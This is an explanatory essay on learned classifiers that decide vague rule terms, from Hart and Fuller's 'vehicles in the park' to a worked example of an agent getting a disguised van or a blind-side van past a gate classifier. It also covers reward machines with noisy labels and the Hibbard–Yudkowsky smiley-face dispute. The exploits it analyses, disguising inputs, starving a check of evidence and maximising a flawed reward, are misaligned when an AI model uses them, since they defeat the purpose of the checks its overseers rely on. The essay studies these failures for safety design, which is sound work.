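# Vague Rule Terms Decided by Learned Classifiers: Whether They Close Loopholes or Move Them

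## Hart, Fuller and the rule against vehicles in the park

A rule applies to a case only if the case meets a condition in the rule, called the norm predicate. In "no vehicles in the park", the norm predicate is "is a vehicle". A rule-maker can try to settle the norm predicate in advance with a written definition (an explicit list or formula), but written definitions leave gaps, and people who stand to gain from those gaps look for them. AI systems trained to score well against a written test also find such gaps.

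One remedy for gaps in a written definition is to leave the word undefined and let someone judge each case, as courts have long done. In AI, the judge is often a classifier trained on examples or a language model that receives the rule in words and returns a verdict. A learned predicate is a norm predicate whose truth a trained model decides. It may close the gaps in the written definition, or it may only move them to the cases the model misclassifies. Philosophers and lawyers developed much of the vocabulary for this problem in the mid-twentieth century, along with the example of the rule against vehicles in the park.

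### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian mathematician and philosopher, introduced the idea of "open texture" in 1945, and it gives one reason why a longer definition may not settle every case. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) state in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the facts about the world determine whether P holds of a. What speakers have said or done so far, including any attempt to stipulate the meaning of P, does not settle such a case.

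Waismann himself imagines a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but also emits a new sort of radiation. The old definition distinguished gold from other metals, which was all anyone had needed, and nobody had thought to specify whether a substance with unknown radiation would count. Shapiro and Roberts also quote a more ordinary example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, the word "mother". Technology can now separate the woman who produces the egg from the woman who carries the fetus, and both from the woman who rears the child. People had taken for granted that these roles went together, so the older use of the word doesn't settle which of the three is the real mother.

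Vagueness differs from open texture. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because their use varies over a range of cases that everybody already knows about. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove this kind of doubt. People can agree, for instance, to call a man tall if he stands at least 1.835 meters. Such rules cannot remove open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will come from. Once a strange case has turned up, speakers can rule it in or out, let the word take on two senses, or coin a new term such as "gestational mother", but another unforeseen case can still raise new doubts.

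Philosophers disagree about which words have open texture. Many hold that words for natural kinds do not, because science will eventually discover what gold is (its atomic number, say) and so settle the strange cases. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, finds no consensus on which concepts have the property. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for blurring questions of meaning with questions of knowledge, and for treating open texture as a mere possibility of vagueness. These disputes matter less for "vehicle" than for "gold", because "vehicle" is a word for things people make, and Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively right that such words, including "car", have open texture.

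### Hart's core and penumbra

The park rule comes from a 1957 Harvard lecture by the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958). Hart was answering the American legal realists, who had stressed how little written rules settle when courts decide cases. He thought they had paid too much attention to the difficult cases. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly forbids an automobile, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes.

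Hart concluded that general words must have a core of standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate, let alone govern each other by rules. He also concluded that around this core lies a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. In the penumbra, Hart wrote, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". By "classifier" he meant a person, normally a judge, and his point was about responsibility. Nothing about a toy car settles whether it is a vehicle under the rule, so somebody has to choose and answer for the choice.

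A judge can use logic to work out what follows if an airplane counts as a vehicle, but not to decide whether it counts. To decide well in the penumbra, the judge therefore has to consider the social aims and policies the rule ought to serve. In his later book *The Concept of Law*, Hart described this as discretion, close to a small act of legislation.

Hart also described a bad way to decide what counts as a vehicle, and his example is a short written definition. Suppose a judge thinks of an ordinary car and picks out three of its features: it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. The judge then treats the three as necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle in every context. Under this definition, the rule forbids an electric toy car but allows a bicycle and an airplane. The definition is clear, but it is wrong both in what it forbids and in what it allows,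 because the judge took it from a typical case without asking what the rule was for.

A judge can read a rule narrowly without being blind in this way. Hart discussed a real statute against taking a stolen vehicle across state lines, under which a court had to decide whether a stolen airplane counted as a vehicle. A judge might exclude the airplane on the ground that a criminal statute should mean what would immediately come to an ordinary person's mind. Hart noted that this is itself a social policy, though possibly a bad one.

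Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Waismann, but Bix argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that he used it differently. Waismann meant the doubts that extreme hypothetical circumstances could raise about a word. On this reading, Hart argued for discretion mainly on policy grounds, holding that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves them room to choose. A careful drafter could think of bicycles and roller skates when writing the rule and list them, but nobody can list Waismann's cases, and a thorough search for gaps will eventually find them.

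### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller's reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), appeared in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Fuller attacked the idea that words alone could fix a rule's core, though he did not object much to the penumbra.

Fuller began by setting out Hart's theory as he understood it. On that theory, interpretation mostly means finding what a single word refers to. The word has the same standard instance in every context, whatever the rule's purpose, and a judge who applies the word to that instance does nothing creative. The judge considers purpose only in borderline cases. Fuller rejected the starting assumption that interpretation is mostly about single words, because judges commonly have to interpret a sentence, a paragraph or a whole page, and a paragraph has no standard instance.

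Fuller then explained the easy cases differently from Hart. People can turn away a noisy automobile without stopping to ask what the park rule is for, because every plausible purpose gives the same answer. Whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to save strollers from injury, the automobile must be kept out. On this view, readers always use the rule's purpose, even when they don't notice.

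In another example, some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. This raises the question of whether the truck falls in the rule's core or its penumbra. If words fix the core, the memorial is unlawful, because a working truck is about as clear an example of a vehicle as there is. Yet hardly anyone would think the rule was made to prevent such a memorial.

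Fuller's second example was a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. An officer arrests a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, upright and gently snoring. The officer also arrests a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law. He plainly thought not, since "sleep" in this statute could mean something like spreading oneself out to spend the night.

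Fuller's last example was the fragment "All improvements must be promptly reported to ...". If the sentence ends with "the head nurse", the improvements are those of patients. If it ends with the town planning authority, they are buildings. A reader who has only the fragment can hardly tell what "improvements" means, and readers complete it by asking what evil the rule is meant to avert and what good it is meant to promote. Fuller concluded that a judge has to do something about a case, not just file it under the right heading like a library clerk, and cannot know what to do without knowing what the rule is for.

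### Schauer on formality

Fifty years later, in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the law professor Frederick Schauer (2008) clarified what Hart and Fuller had disagreed about. He thought Fuller's philosophy of language was poor but his examples were good. Fuller's memorial truck is a hard case only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought of the rule. So the conventions of a community of speakers give the words a meaning of their own, and that meaning sometimes leads to the wrong answer.

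"Vehicle" blurs this point a little, since one might say that a truck bolted to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Schauer preferred the examples of the snoring passenger, who was asleep by any physiological test, and the New York case of *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property. Its words were clear, but the judges disagreed over whether to apply them literally, and the court refused to.

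Schauer therefore sees the dispute as one about how formal a legal system should be, and whether officials may set aside a rule's plain words when they produce a bad result. Hart had come close to saying, in *The Concept of Law*, that every rule carries an open-ended "unless". Schauer called that a mistake and attributed it to a common-law lawyer's habit of mind. A legal system can decide to tolerate some bad results in order to deny judges, bureaucrats and police officers the power to rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that another outcome would be better. American courts have sometimes done this. In 1978 the Supreme Court enforced the plain meaning of the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars. In 1985 it held a claimant to a filing deadline "prior to December 31", rejecting the argument that Congress had obviously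 meant to include the 31st.

The argument shows that literal reading has a benefit, but not that it is better. The value of that benefit depends on how much one trusts the person who would otherwise decide.

The disagreement between Hart and Fuller also narrowed over time. In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could draw the line between core and penumbra by purpose or intention instead of by language. On Schauer's account, this left open whether a system must do so to count as law, as Fuller believed, and how often judges do so in practice. The second question is empirical, and experimenters have since tested such cases on ordinary people and language models. Schauer declined to name a winner. He asked readers to remember, alongside Fuller's truck, the driver of a pickup carrying a family and a picnic who sees the sign and turns around. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*,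 saw a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side, but thought it overlooked how much readers rely on purpose without noticing.

### Two ways for a literal rule to fail

Read literally, the park rule forbids the truck memorial, which its purpose allows, and the station rule allows the man with the blanket to stay, which its purpose forbids. A check raises a false alarm when it flags an acceptable case like the memorial, and gives a false pass when it lets through a case like the man with the blanket. A loophole is usually understood as an opening for false passes, which people can exploit deliberately by satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. People can also exploit false alarms, as when citizens invoked the park rule against the truck because they disliked its look, not because of traffic.

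The legal scholar Leo Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, rejects the usual account, that loopholes arise where a rule's wording departs from its purpose, for most loopholes. His counterexample, also given in the short essay *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, is the killer amendment. A legislator proposes a change to a bill in order to sink it, and under ordinary procedure the chamber then never votes on the original bill against the status quo. This looks like the exploitation of a loophole, yet the wording of the voting rules matches their purpose. The problem arises from how votes combine, and voting theory shows that every halfway plausible voting system is open to it. Katz and Sandroni (2023), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic behind It*, prove a broader result. They show that all reasonable legal systems are extremely manipulable by open schemes that involve no misrepresentation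 and break no law, and that rules against evasion can have only limited success. If that is right, some loopholes would remain even if every word were judged perfectly. A better judge of "vehicle" could close only those where a rule's wording departs from its purpose.

The 1958 articles are about judges and don't consider someone looking for such a gap. On Hart's original account, that person's best plan is to avoid the penumbra, where a judge will decide by social aims and may well rule against him. He should instead find something that is as bad as a car but plainly not a vehicle, such as a galloping horse if the concern is injury, or a loudspeaker if it is noise. The rule's wording allows both until the rule-maker writes a new rule. But the gap stays in the same place, and the rule-maker can find it the same way he did, by reading the rule as ordinary English.

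Under Fuller's account that plan fails, at least in principle. A purposive judge, who considers what the rule is for as well as its words, can fine the man with the blanket. Fuller left open how far such a judge may stretch a word, such as whether "vehicle" could cover the horse. The hunter now has to persuade the judge about the rule's purpose, which is not written on the sign. Both purposes that Fuller mentioned, quiet and safety, count against a noisy automobile, but a silent electric cart threatens only safety, and a parked truck with its engine running disturbs only the quiet. Readers who commented on Tamanaha's post suggested preventing exhaust fumes and damage to the grass, which gives the driver of the cart more purposes to argue for.

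Someone looking for a loophole can also manipulate the facts, for example by parking a truck on a plinth for the weekend and calling it a memorial. A judge who would allow a real memorial has to tell the two apart, and can get this wrong. This problem doesn't arise if the judge excludes every truck.

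## How a learned classifier enters a formal rule, and how an agent can exploit it

A program can enforce the park rule only if the rule is in a form the program can check. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is one such form. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) writes F p for "p is forbidden" and O p for "p is obligatory", so F p means the same as O ¬p, an obligation that p be false. Any condition goes after a vertical bar, so the park rule becomes F(vehicle | park), which forbids anything in the park from being a vehicle. The rule is violated when the recorded facts imply that something is both in the park and a vehicle.

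Alcaraz also uses norms that define what counts as what. For example, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the manager takes it. A written definition of "vehicle" is a set of such norms: a van counts as a vehicle, a lorry counts as a vehicle, and so on.

The rule can also be written in temporal logic, which describes how states of the world follow one another, as G ¬(park ∧ vehicle), where G means "at every moment". *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) likewise treats a prohibition as a norm that forbids certain effects at all times. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) accepts that temporal logic can describe what agents do, but uses a paradox built from real-life norms to cast doubt on whether it can represent what they ought to do. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016) replies that the paradox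 defeats only one translation, which reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". For the park, the formula only has to work as a test, so that a course of events complies if the formula is true of it. If a van drives in, the formula is false of that course of events, but the prohibition stays in force.

Both formulas contain the word "vehicle", and neither explains it.

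### From a true label to a score

Computer scientists supply the explanation separately, through a labelling function, which takes a state of the world and returns the propositions that are true in it. For a van on the lawn it returns "park" and "vehicle", and for a picnic it returns only "park". The formula takes these propositions as given, so the labelling function has to resolve every doubt that occupied Hart and Fuller.

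*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research using such formulas ignores errors in the labels. But a self-driving car has to judge from obstructed cameras and laser sensors whether the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing. In practice, a trained model often does the labelling. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the designer picks a threshold. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a proposition counts as true if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.5.

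The classifier can be a general-purpose model. In the 2024 paper, the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o pictures of a simulated road and asked for the color of the square the agent was on. Its answers were nearly as useful for tracking the task as those of a network trained on true labels.

Replacing the true label with a thresholded score changes the rule, even though the sign at the gate stays the same. The original rule depended on whether the thing on the lawn was a vehicle. The program instead forbids anything whose camera image scores 0.5 or more. The two conditions can give different results because the image leaves out something that matters, or because the model gives the wrong score to an image that leaves out nothing that matters.

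### The agent's problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Developers of language models often use a form of it called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to one question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below that average.

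Write value(p) for what a plan p is worth to the agent, and score(p) for the classifier's output when the agent carries out the plan. The rule-maker wants the agent to maximize value(p) over the plans that are not violations. The agent's actual problem is different:

maximize value(p) subject to score(p) < 0.5

The two problems have the same answer if the classifier is right about the most valuable plans, no matter how often it is wrong about the others. A single error among the most valuable plans may be enough to make the answers differ.

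*Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?* (Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues, 2023) sets up a similar problem for legal rules. It separates explicit rules, which a program can enforce in advance, from implicit rules, which a judge or legal expert can apply only to individual cases afterwards. The agent looks for the highest-utility sequence of actions that satisfies the explicit rules, and it ignores the implicit ones. The paper warns that such a system could be a very efficient tool for breaking the law.

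Alcaraz describes an agent that keeps running estimates of the reward and the violations to expect from each action. It takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected violations stay under a cap. Alcaraz finds this design prone to "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms it is supposed to follow. Alcaraz doubts that drafting the norms more carefully would solve the problem, because conceptual flaws have escaped notice many times in the history of computing.

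### A worked example

Suppose a delivery firm wants to carry parcels through the park, and a planning agent decides how to do it. A camera at the gate sends an image of each arrival to a classifier, and the gate opens if the score is below 0.5. The table lists seven plans with invented numbers. Each plan's value is what one trip is worth to the firm. The third column gives the share of people who call the plan a violation when they know all the facts.

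| Plan | Value | People calling it a violation | Classifier's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van | 10 | 99% | 0.97 |
| Van under a printed cover | 9.5 | 99% | 0.04 |
| Van on the camera's blind side | 9 | 99% | 0.10 |
| Electric cargo cart | 8 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Quad bike | 7 | 90% | 0.35 |
| Bicycle with trailer | 4 | 30% | 0.20 |
| Handcart | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |

The first case replaces the classifier with a written definition that lists cars, vans, lorries, buses and motorcycles. An attendant who knows the true facts applies it. All three van plans fail, because the definition still applies to a van under a cover. The best remaining plan is the electric cargo cart, worth 8, which nobody thought to list even though 95% of people call it a violation.

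The classifier closes this loophole. Its training images included enough carts and buggies for it to give the cargo cart a score of 0.90, so the gate stays shut. But the agent then wraps the van in a cloth printed with leaves. The van's score drops from 0.97 to 0.04, so the gate opens and the firm earns 9.5 a trip. On these numbers the classifier has made things worse, because a van now drives through the park, while the list would have let in only a cart.

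The comparison slightly favors the list. Applying a rule about vans requires someone to recognize a van, and the example gives that job to an attendant who makes no mistakes. If the list relied on the same camera and a model that recognizes vans, the covered van might get past it too.

A gatekeeper could also require every plan to pass both the list and the classifier. This closes the gaps that only one of them has, since the list stops the vans and the classifier stops the cart. The agent then takes the quad bike, which passes both.

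### Successive repairs

Suppose the park authority repairs the classifier. It photographs covered vans, labels them as violations and retrains the model, which now gives them a high score. The agent moves to its next plan and drives an uncovered van past the side of the gate that the camera does not reach. The image shows little more than an empty path and scores 0.10. More training images would not help, because an image of an empty path should get a low score, so the authority has to install a second camera.

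With both van plans closed, the agent sends the quad bike, worth 7. The cameras show it clearly and nothing disguises it, but the model gives it 0.35, perhaps because the people who labelled the training images thought of quad bikes as toys. The authority corrects the labels and retrains the model again.

The agent then sends a bicycle with a trailer, worth 4. Only 30% of people call this a violation, and the classifier's score of 0.20 is not far from that. The case lies in Hart's penumbra, so the authority has to decide whether the classifier is wrong before it can correct it. If the authority forbids the trailer, the agent uses the handcart instead.

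Each repair lowered the value of the agent's best plan, from 9.5 to 9, then 7, then 4, but each came after the agent had found the gap. The example also assumes that a repair changes no other score, which retraining a real model does not guarantee.

Lowering the threshold would have been a poor substitute. A threshold of 0.3 would block the quad bike and still allow the trailer. But to block the covered van, the gate would have to refuse every plan that scores 0.04 or more, including the trailer at 0.20, leaving only the handcart out of the seven plans.

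A penalty does no better than a threshold. If the designer subtracts w times the score from the value of each plan, the open van stays the best plan while w is below about 0.54. From there until w reaches 375, the covered van is best, because its score is so low that the penalty barely reduces its value. Alcaraz separately objects that such penalties turn compliance into a preference that the agent can trade against its task.

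Fratrič and colleagues make a method of the cycle of search and repair. Their agent finds a highly profitable sequence of actions, and the program generates close variants of it. A human expert labels some of these variants as compliant or not. The program then looks for a formal expression that covers many of the violations and few of the compliant cases, adds it to the explicit rules, and lets the agent search again. The method relies on the assumption that violations cluster into schemes, each with its own peak of profit, which fits the park plans fairly well. But it also needs an expert who knows what happened. An expert who labelled cases from the gate camera would label the van on the blind side compliant every time.

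### Three kinds of exploit

The quad bike is a semantic exploit. The check wrongly excludes quad bikes from "vehicle", a mistake anyone can state in ordinary words. Written definitions also have semantic exploits, such as the cargo cart.

The van under the printed cover is an artifact exploit. It passes because of a feature irrelevant to the rule, here a pattern of leaves. The classifier gives an ordinary van 0.97, so it does not leave out vans in general. A person looking at the same image sees a van with a cloth over it.

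The van on the blind side gets through because the evidence is misleading. Even a classifier with exactly the right concept of a vehicle may open the gate when the image gives a false or incomplete picture of the case.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A semantic exploit calls for a better statement of the concept or better labels. An artifact exploit calls for a model that does not depend on the irrelevant feature, and misleading evidence calls for better information. In the example, a second camera would not have helped the authority if the problem had been the quad bike.

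Three tests help to tell the exploits apart:

- **Relabelling by informed people.** One group of people learns all the facts, and another sees only what the classifier received. If the first group calls the case a violation and the second does not, the evidence was misleading. If both groups call it a violation, the fault lies in the classifier. If the informed group is itself divided, as over the trailer, it may be wrong to speak of an exploit at all.
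- **A separately trained classifier.** A second model, trained on different images, scores the same case. It will probably not share the first model's weakness for printed leaves, so a large disagreement suggests an artifact. If its labels came from people with the same idea of a quad bike, it will repeat the semantic error. It will also pass the van on the blind side, because it receives the same empty image.
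- **Removal of the irrelevant feature.** An investigator takes off the cover, changes nothing else, and sees the score return to 0.97. The quad bike has no such feature to remove, and painting it another color leaves it near 0.35.

No single test is enough. Moving the van a few meters into the camera's view also raises the score to 0.97, so someone relying on the removal test alone could mistake misleading evidence for an artifact. Agreement from the second classifier is weak evidence if both models learned from the same images, because they may share a weakness.

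The boundaries between the kinds are also unclear. Suppose the firm improves its cover until the van looks like a hedge even to a person watching the screen. At some point an artifact exploit becomes misleading evidence, and there may be no sharp line between them. Or suppose the classifier has learned that vehicles have number plates, and the firm removes the plate. The mistake looks semantic because it is easy to put into words, but it also looks like an artifact because a plate has nothing to do with noise or danger in a park.

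Whether a feature counts as irrelevant also depends on what one thinks the rule is for. People who think the park rule protects quiet may therefore disagree with people who think it protects safety about whether the feature that got a silent cart through was relevant.

In written cases, misleading evidence is harder to tell from an artifact, because the wording that conveys the evidence can itself affect the judge's decision. If the firm attaches a false note saying "authorized maintenance equipment", a language-model judge may treat the note as true, which is misleading evidence. It may also respond to the official tone whatever the facts are, which is an artifact. Showing the judge the same note with proof that it is false would help to separate the two.

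### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose the authority tests its classifier on a large sample of ordinary violations and finds that it wrongly passes 1% of them. That rate applies to violations that nobody selected for their scores. An agent that searches tries many plans and keeps one that passes, so it needs the classifier to pass only one violation that serves its goal.

If each of 500 distinct violations has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing the classifier, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. An agent that tries 69 violations has about an even chance of finding one that passes. To keep the chance below 1% over 500 violations, the authority would need a false-pass rate of about 1 in 50,000.

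Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Real errors tend to come in groups, because a model that misjudges one covered van will probably misjudge the next. At the same average error rate, grouping makes it less likely that any of 500 attempts will pass, since the agent may never try a cover. But if the agent does find that a cover works, the discovery is more useful to it, because every covered van then gets through.

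An agent can learn to exploit a fixed blind spot, but not an error that the gate redraws at random on each arrival. Suppose the gate admits 1% of violations at random. An ordinary van then earns 10 on one trip in a hundred, so over 1,000 trips it brings in about 100, while the bicycle with trailer brings in 4,000. Now suppose instead that the 1% of violations that pass are exactly the covered vans. The average error rate is the same, but a firm that has found the cover earns 9.5 on every trip, or 9,500 in all. Researchers have also tested this difference in training, by comparing random-error checks with real ones on models that write code.

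Random error is harmless only if failed attempts carry a penalty. If the firm can send the same van back to the gate all day without penalty, 500 arrivals give it the same 99.3% chance of getting in once. Because the van needs about 100 attempts on average, a penalty of slightly more than 0.06 for each refusal is enough to make the trailer the better plan.

### Reward machines with noisy labels

Li and colleagues studied label errors in reward machines, which are automata that define an agent's reward. A reward machine changes state when labelled events occur, to track the agent's progress through a task. In their gold-mining example, a robot on a grid has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The event "gold" moves the machine from its starting state to a second state, and the event "depot" then gives the robot a reward of 1.

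Four cells on the right of the grid contain gold. Two cells nearer the robot contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold but is worth nothing. The robot cannot reliably tell the two apart, and its model estimates the probability that each cell contains gold. It gives one of the pyrite cells a probability of 0.6.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of using these probabilities:

- **Applying a threshold.** The robot treats any cell above 0.5 as gold. It often dug at the pyrite cell with 0.6 and went straight to the depot, where it earned nothing.
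- **Adding up the probabilities as if each dig were independent.** At a cell with a probability of 0.3, the estimated chance of having gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 1 − 0.7^k after k digs. The robot therefore dug again and again in the same place. In reality either every dig in a cell produces gold or none does, so the chance stays at 0.3.
- **Treating repeated digs as linked.** Only the first dig in a cell changes the estimate. The robot dug in several different cells before going to the depot.

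The expression 1 − 0.7^k has the same form as the calculation for 500 violations. It assumes that the draws are independent, which they are not here, so its answer is badly wrong.

The 2022 paper compares two patterns of error more directly. In one version of the grid, the model was slightly wrong about every cell. In the other, it was wrong about a single cell without gold. As Li and colleagues increased the errors, the threshold method did well while every error stayed small, because no cell crossed 0.5, but it failed as soon as one cell did. The number of correct labels would therefore have been a poor guide to the robot's success.

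In another of their tasks, the agent has to drive through an intersection with a traffic light to fetch a package, and its only camera faces forward. If it crosses in reverse, it cannot see the light. The light is red less than half the time, so the threshold method labels every reverse crossing as lawful. With this method, the agent often reversed through red lights to save time. Agents that kept track of the uncertainty waited for green. The case resembles the van on the blind side, except that here the agent deprives its own labelling function of evidence.

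Unlike the delivery firm, these robots gain nothing from the classifier's errors, because the true labels determine the reward during training. A robot that brings pyrite to the depot earns no reward for it, and the error only misleads the robot about its own progress.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the park case, because the rewards that train its agent depend on the noisy labels. It builds on the noisy labelling function defined in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), which is derived from how often a sensor detects an event that happened and how often it stays silent when nothing did. In one example, an agent in an office has to find a coffee machine with a sensor for which both rates are 99%. Only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, so when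 the sensor fires, the chance that a machine is there is about 65%, which shows that an average can mislead even without an adversary.

The agent in this example then walks into a wall and stays where it is. Its estimated chance of having reached the coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this error made little practical difference in their experiments, so an agent will not necessarily exploit an error that it could.

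In tests with noisy sensors, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every event, and the agent could not learn the task.

### Gaming a classifier and improving

An agent that faces a classifier can also respond by obeying the rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models classification as a game in which one party chooses a classifier and the other then adapts to it. It defines gaming as using methods that break no rule and are not dishonest but give an unintended advantage. It connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Operators of credit scores often keep their methods secret to prevent gaming, whereas the paper's goal is classifiers that still work when everyone can inspect them.

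Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by their causal effects. A person with features x chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the classifier's output and c is the cost of the change. The change is gaming if it alters the classifier's prediction but not the true label, and improvement if it also changes the true label for the better.

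Their example is a software company that favors applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has caused improvement. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra work is gaming, because it raises applicants' scores without improving their skill. The company cannot tell which case holds from the classifier's accuracy on past applicants.

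In the park, covering the van is gaming and switching to a handcart is improvement. Every plan in the table other than the open van gives up some value. The firm loses 0.5 by covering the van and 8 by switching to a handcart, so it games. The authority could deter this without changing the classifier by fining covered vans heavily enough, but the firm would then consider the blind side, which loses it only 1.

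A flawed classifier can even produce good behavior. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier uses only a feature that has no effect on the true label. People still improve, because changing that feature together with one that does matter is less burdensome than changing it alone. A gate that checked only for number plates might work like this. If removing a plate from a van carried a heavy fine, the cheapest way to arrive without one would be to bring a handcart.

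Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that reward improvement is, in general, at least as hard as discovering which features cause which, because any procedure that reliably does the first could also be used to do the second. The causal facts are obvious for covers and vans, since a cloth does not change what is underneath it, but they are not obvious for hiring.

Miller and colleagues note that methods that treat every response as gaming can produce classifiers that are too conservative and burden people who did nothing wrong. In the park, such a classifier would raise false alarms, for example by turning away every covered pram because vans have used covers. They also observe that the labels "gaming" and "improvement" usually reflect the interests of whoever runs the system. Their definition also needs a true label to compare with the prediction. Since 30% of people call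 the bicycle with a trailer a violation, someone has to decide its true label before anyone can say whether the firm that switches to it has improved.

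## Smiles as a measure of happiness: the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using a learned predicate to make superintelligent machines safe. His article *Super-Intelligent Machines* rejected laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because Hibbard thought nobody could resolve their ambiguities. He wanted to give the machines a motive instead.

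Under the proposal, engineers would first train relatively simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would treat those predictions as reward.

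The agent at the park gate needed a score low enough to get in, but Hibbard's machine would try to maximize its score. A false pass here would therefore reward the machine for something other than human happiness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized the idea in a 2006 draft of a book chapter. He asked whether a machine with such a reward would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He and Hibbard argued about this on public mailing lists that June, and Yudkowsky returned to it in a 2008 blog post.

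### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky began with the number of concepts that fit a set of examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile". Any realistic set of labelled photographs covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and the learner classifies the rest according to its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations over others.

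Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the forest ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The test photographs had the same flaw, so the test could not reveal it. Yudkowsky warned that he had never found a source for the story, and readers who searched for one found only retellings that disagreed on the details, so it is not evidence of how often the problem occurs.

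Suppose the training set labels three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. The machine later becomes superintelligent and encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. The training set is consistent with both a concept that counts the molecular faces as smiles and one that excludes them. Nobody corrected the machine on this point while it was weak, because it could not yet build such faces. Yudkowsky (2006) argued in an earlier email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that by the time it could, correction would come too late, since the programmers' frowns would count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

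The last step explains why the learned concept should differ from the intended one in that case. People reject the molecular face at once, but Yudkowsky thought this is because they know what they want the machine to achieve. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. Fuller had made much the same point with his fragment about "improvements".

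Yudkowsky's other example resembles Waismann's open texture. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people who labeled the pictures had not yet needed to decide such cases, and the considerations that matter in them had no influence on the labels.

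### Telling cases apart and classifying them

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's smiley-face example rests on two contradictory assumptions, that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and that it is too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recognizer more accurate than any person, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures.

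Yudkowsky accepted that the machine could tell the two apart. Any program can do that by checking whether two images have the same pixels. But to classify them, it also has to put each in the category its makers intended, and nothing in an image shows which category that is. In a second message under the same title, Yudkowsky (2006) reversed the tank story by supposing that the researchers had wanted a weather detector, but a slightly different algorithm had learned to find tanks from the same photographs. They would have called that network stupid, though it did exactly what the researchers in the original story wanted. A network the size of a planet, given the same examples, could fail in the same way.

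The charge of contradiction also does not account for the order in which Hibbard's design is built. The recognizer comes from relatively simple machines, and the engineers freeze it before the superintelligence exists. The superintelligence could know everything about faces and still receive its reward from the older recognizer.

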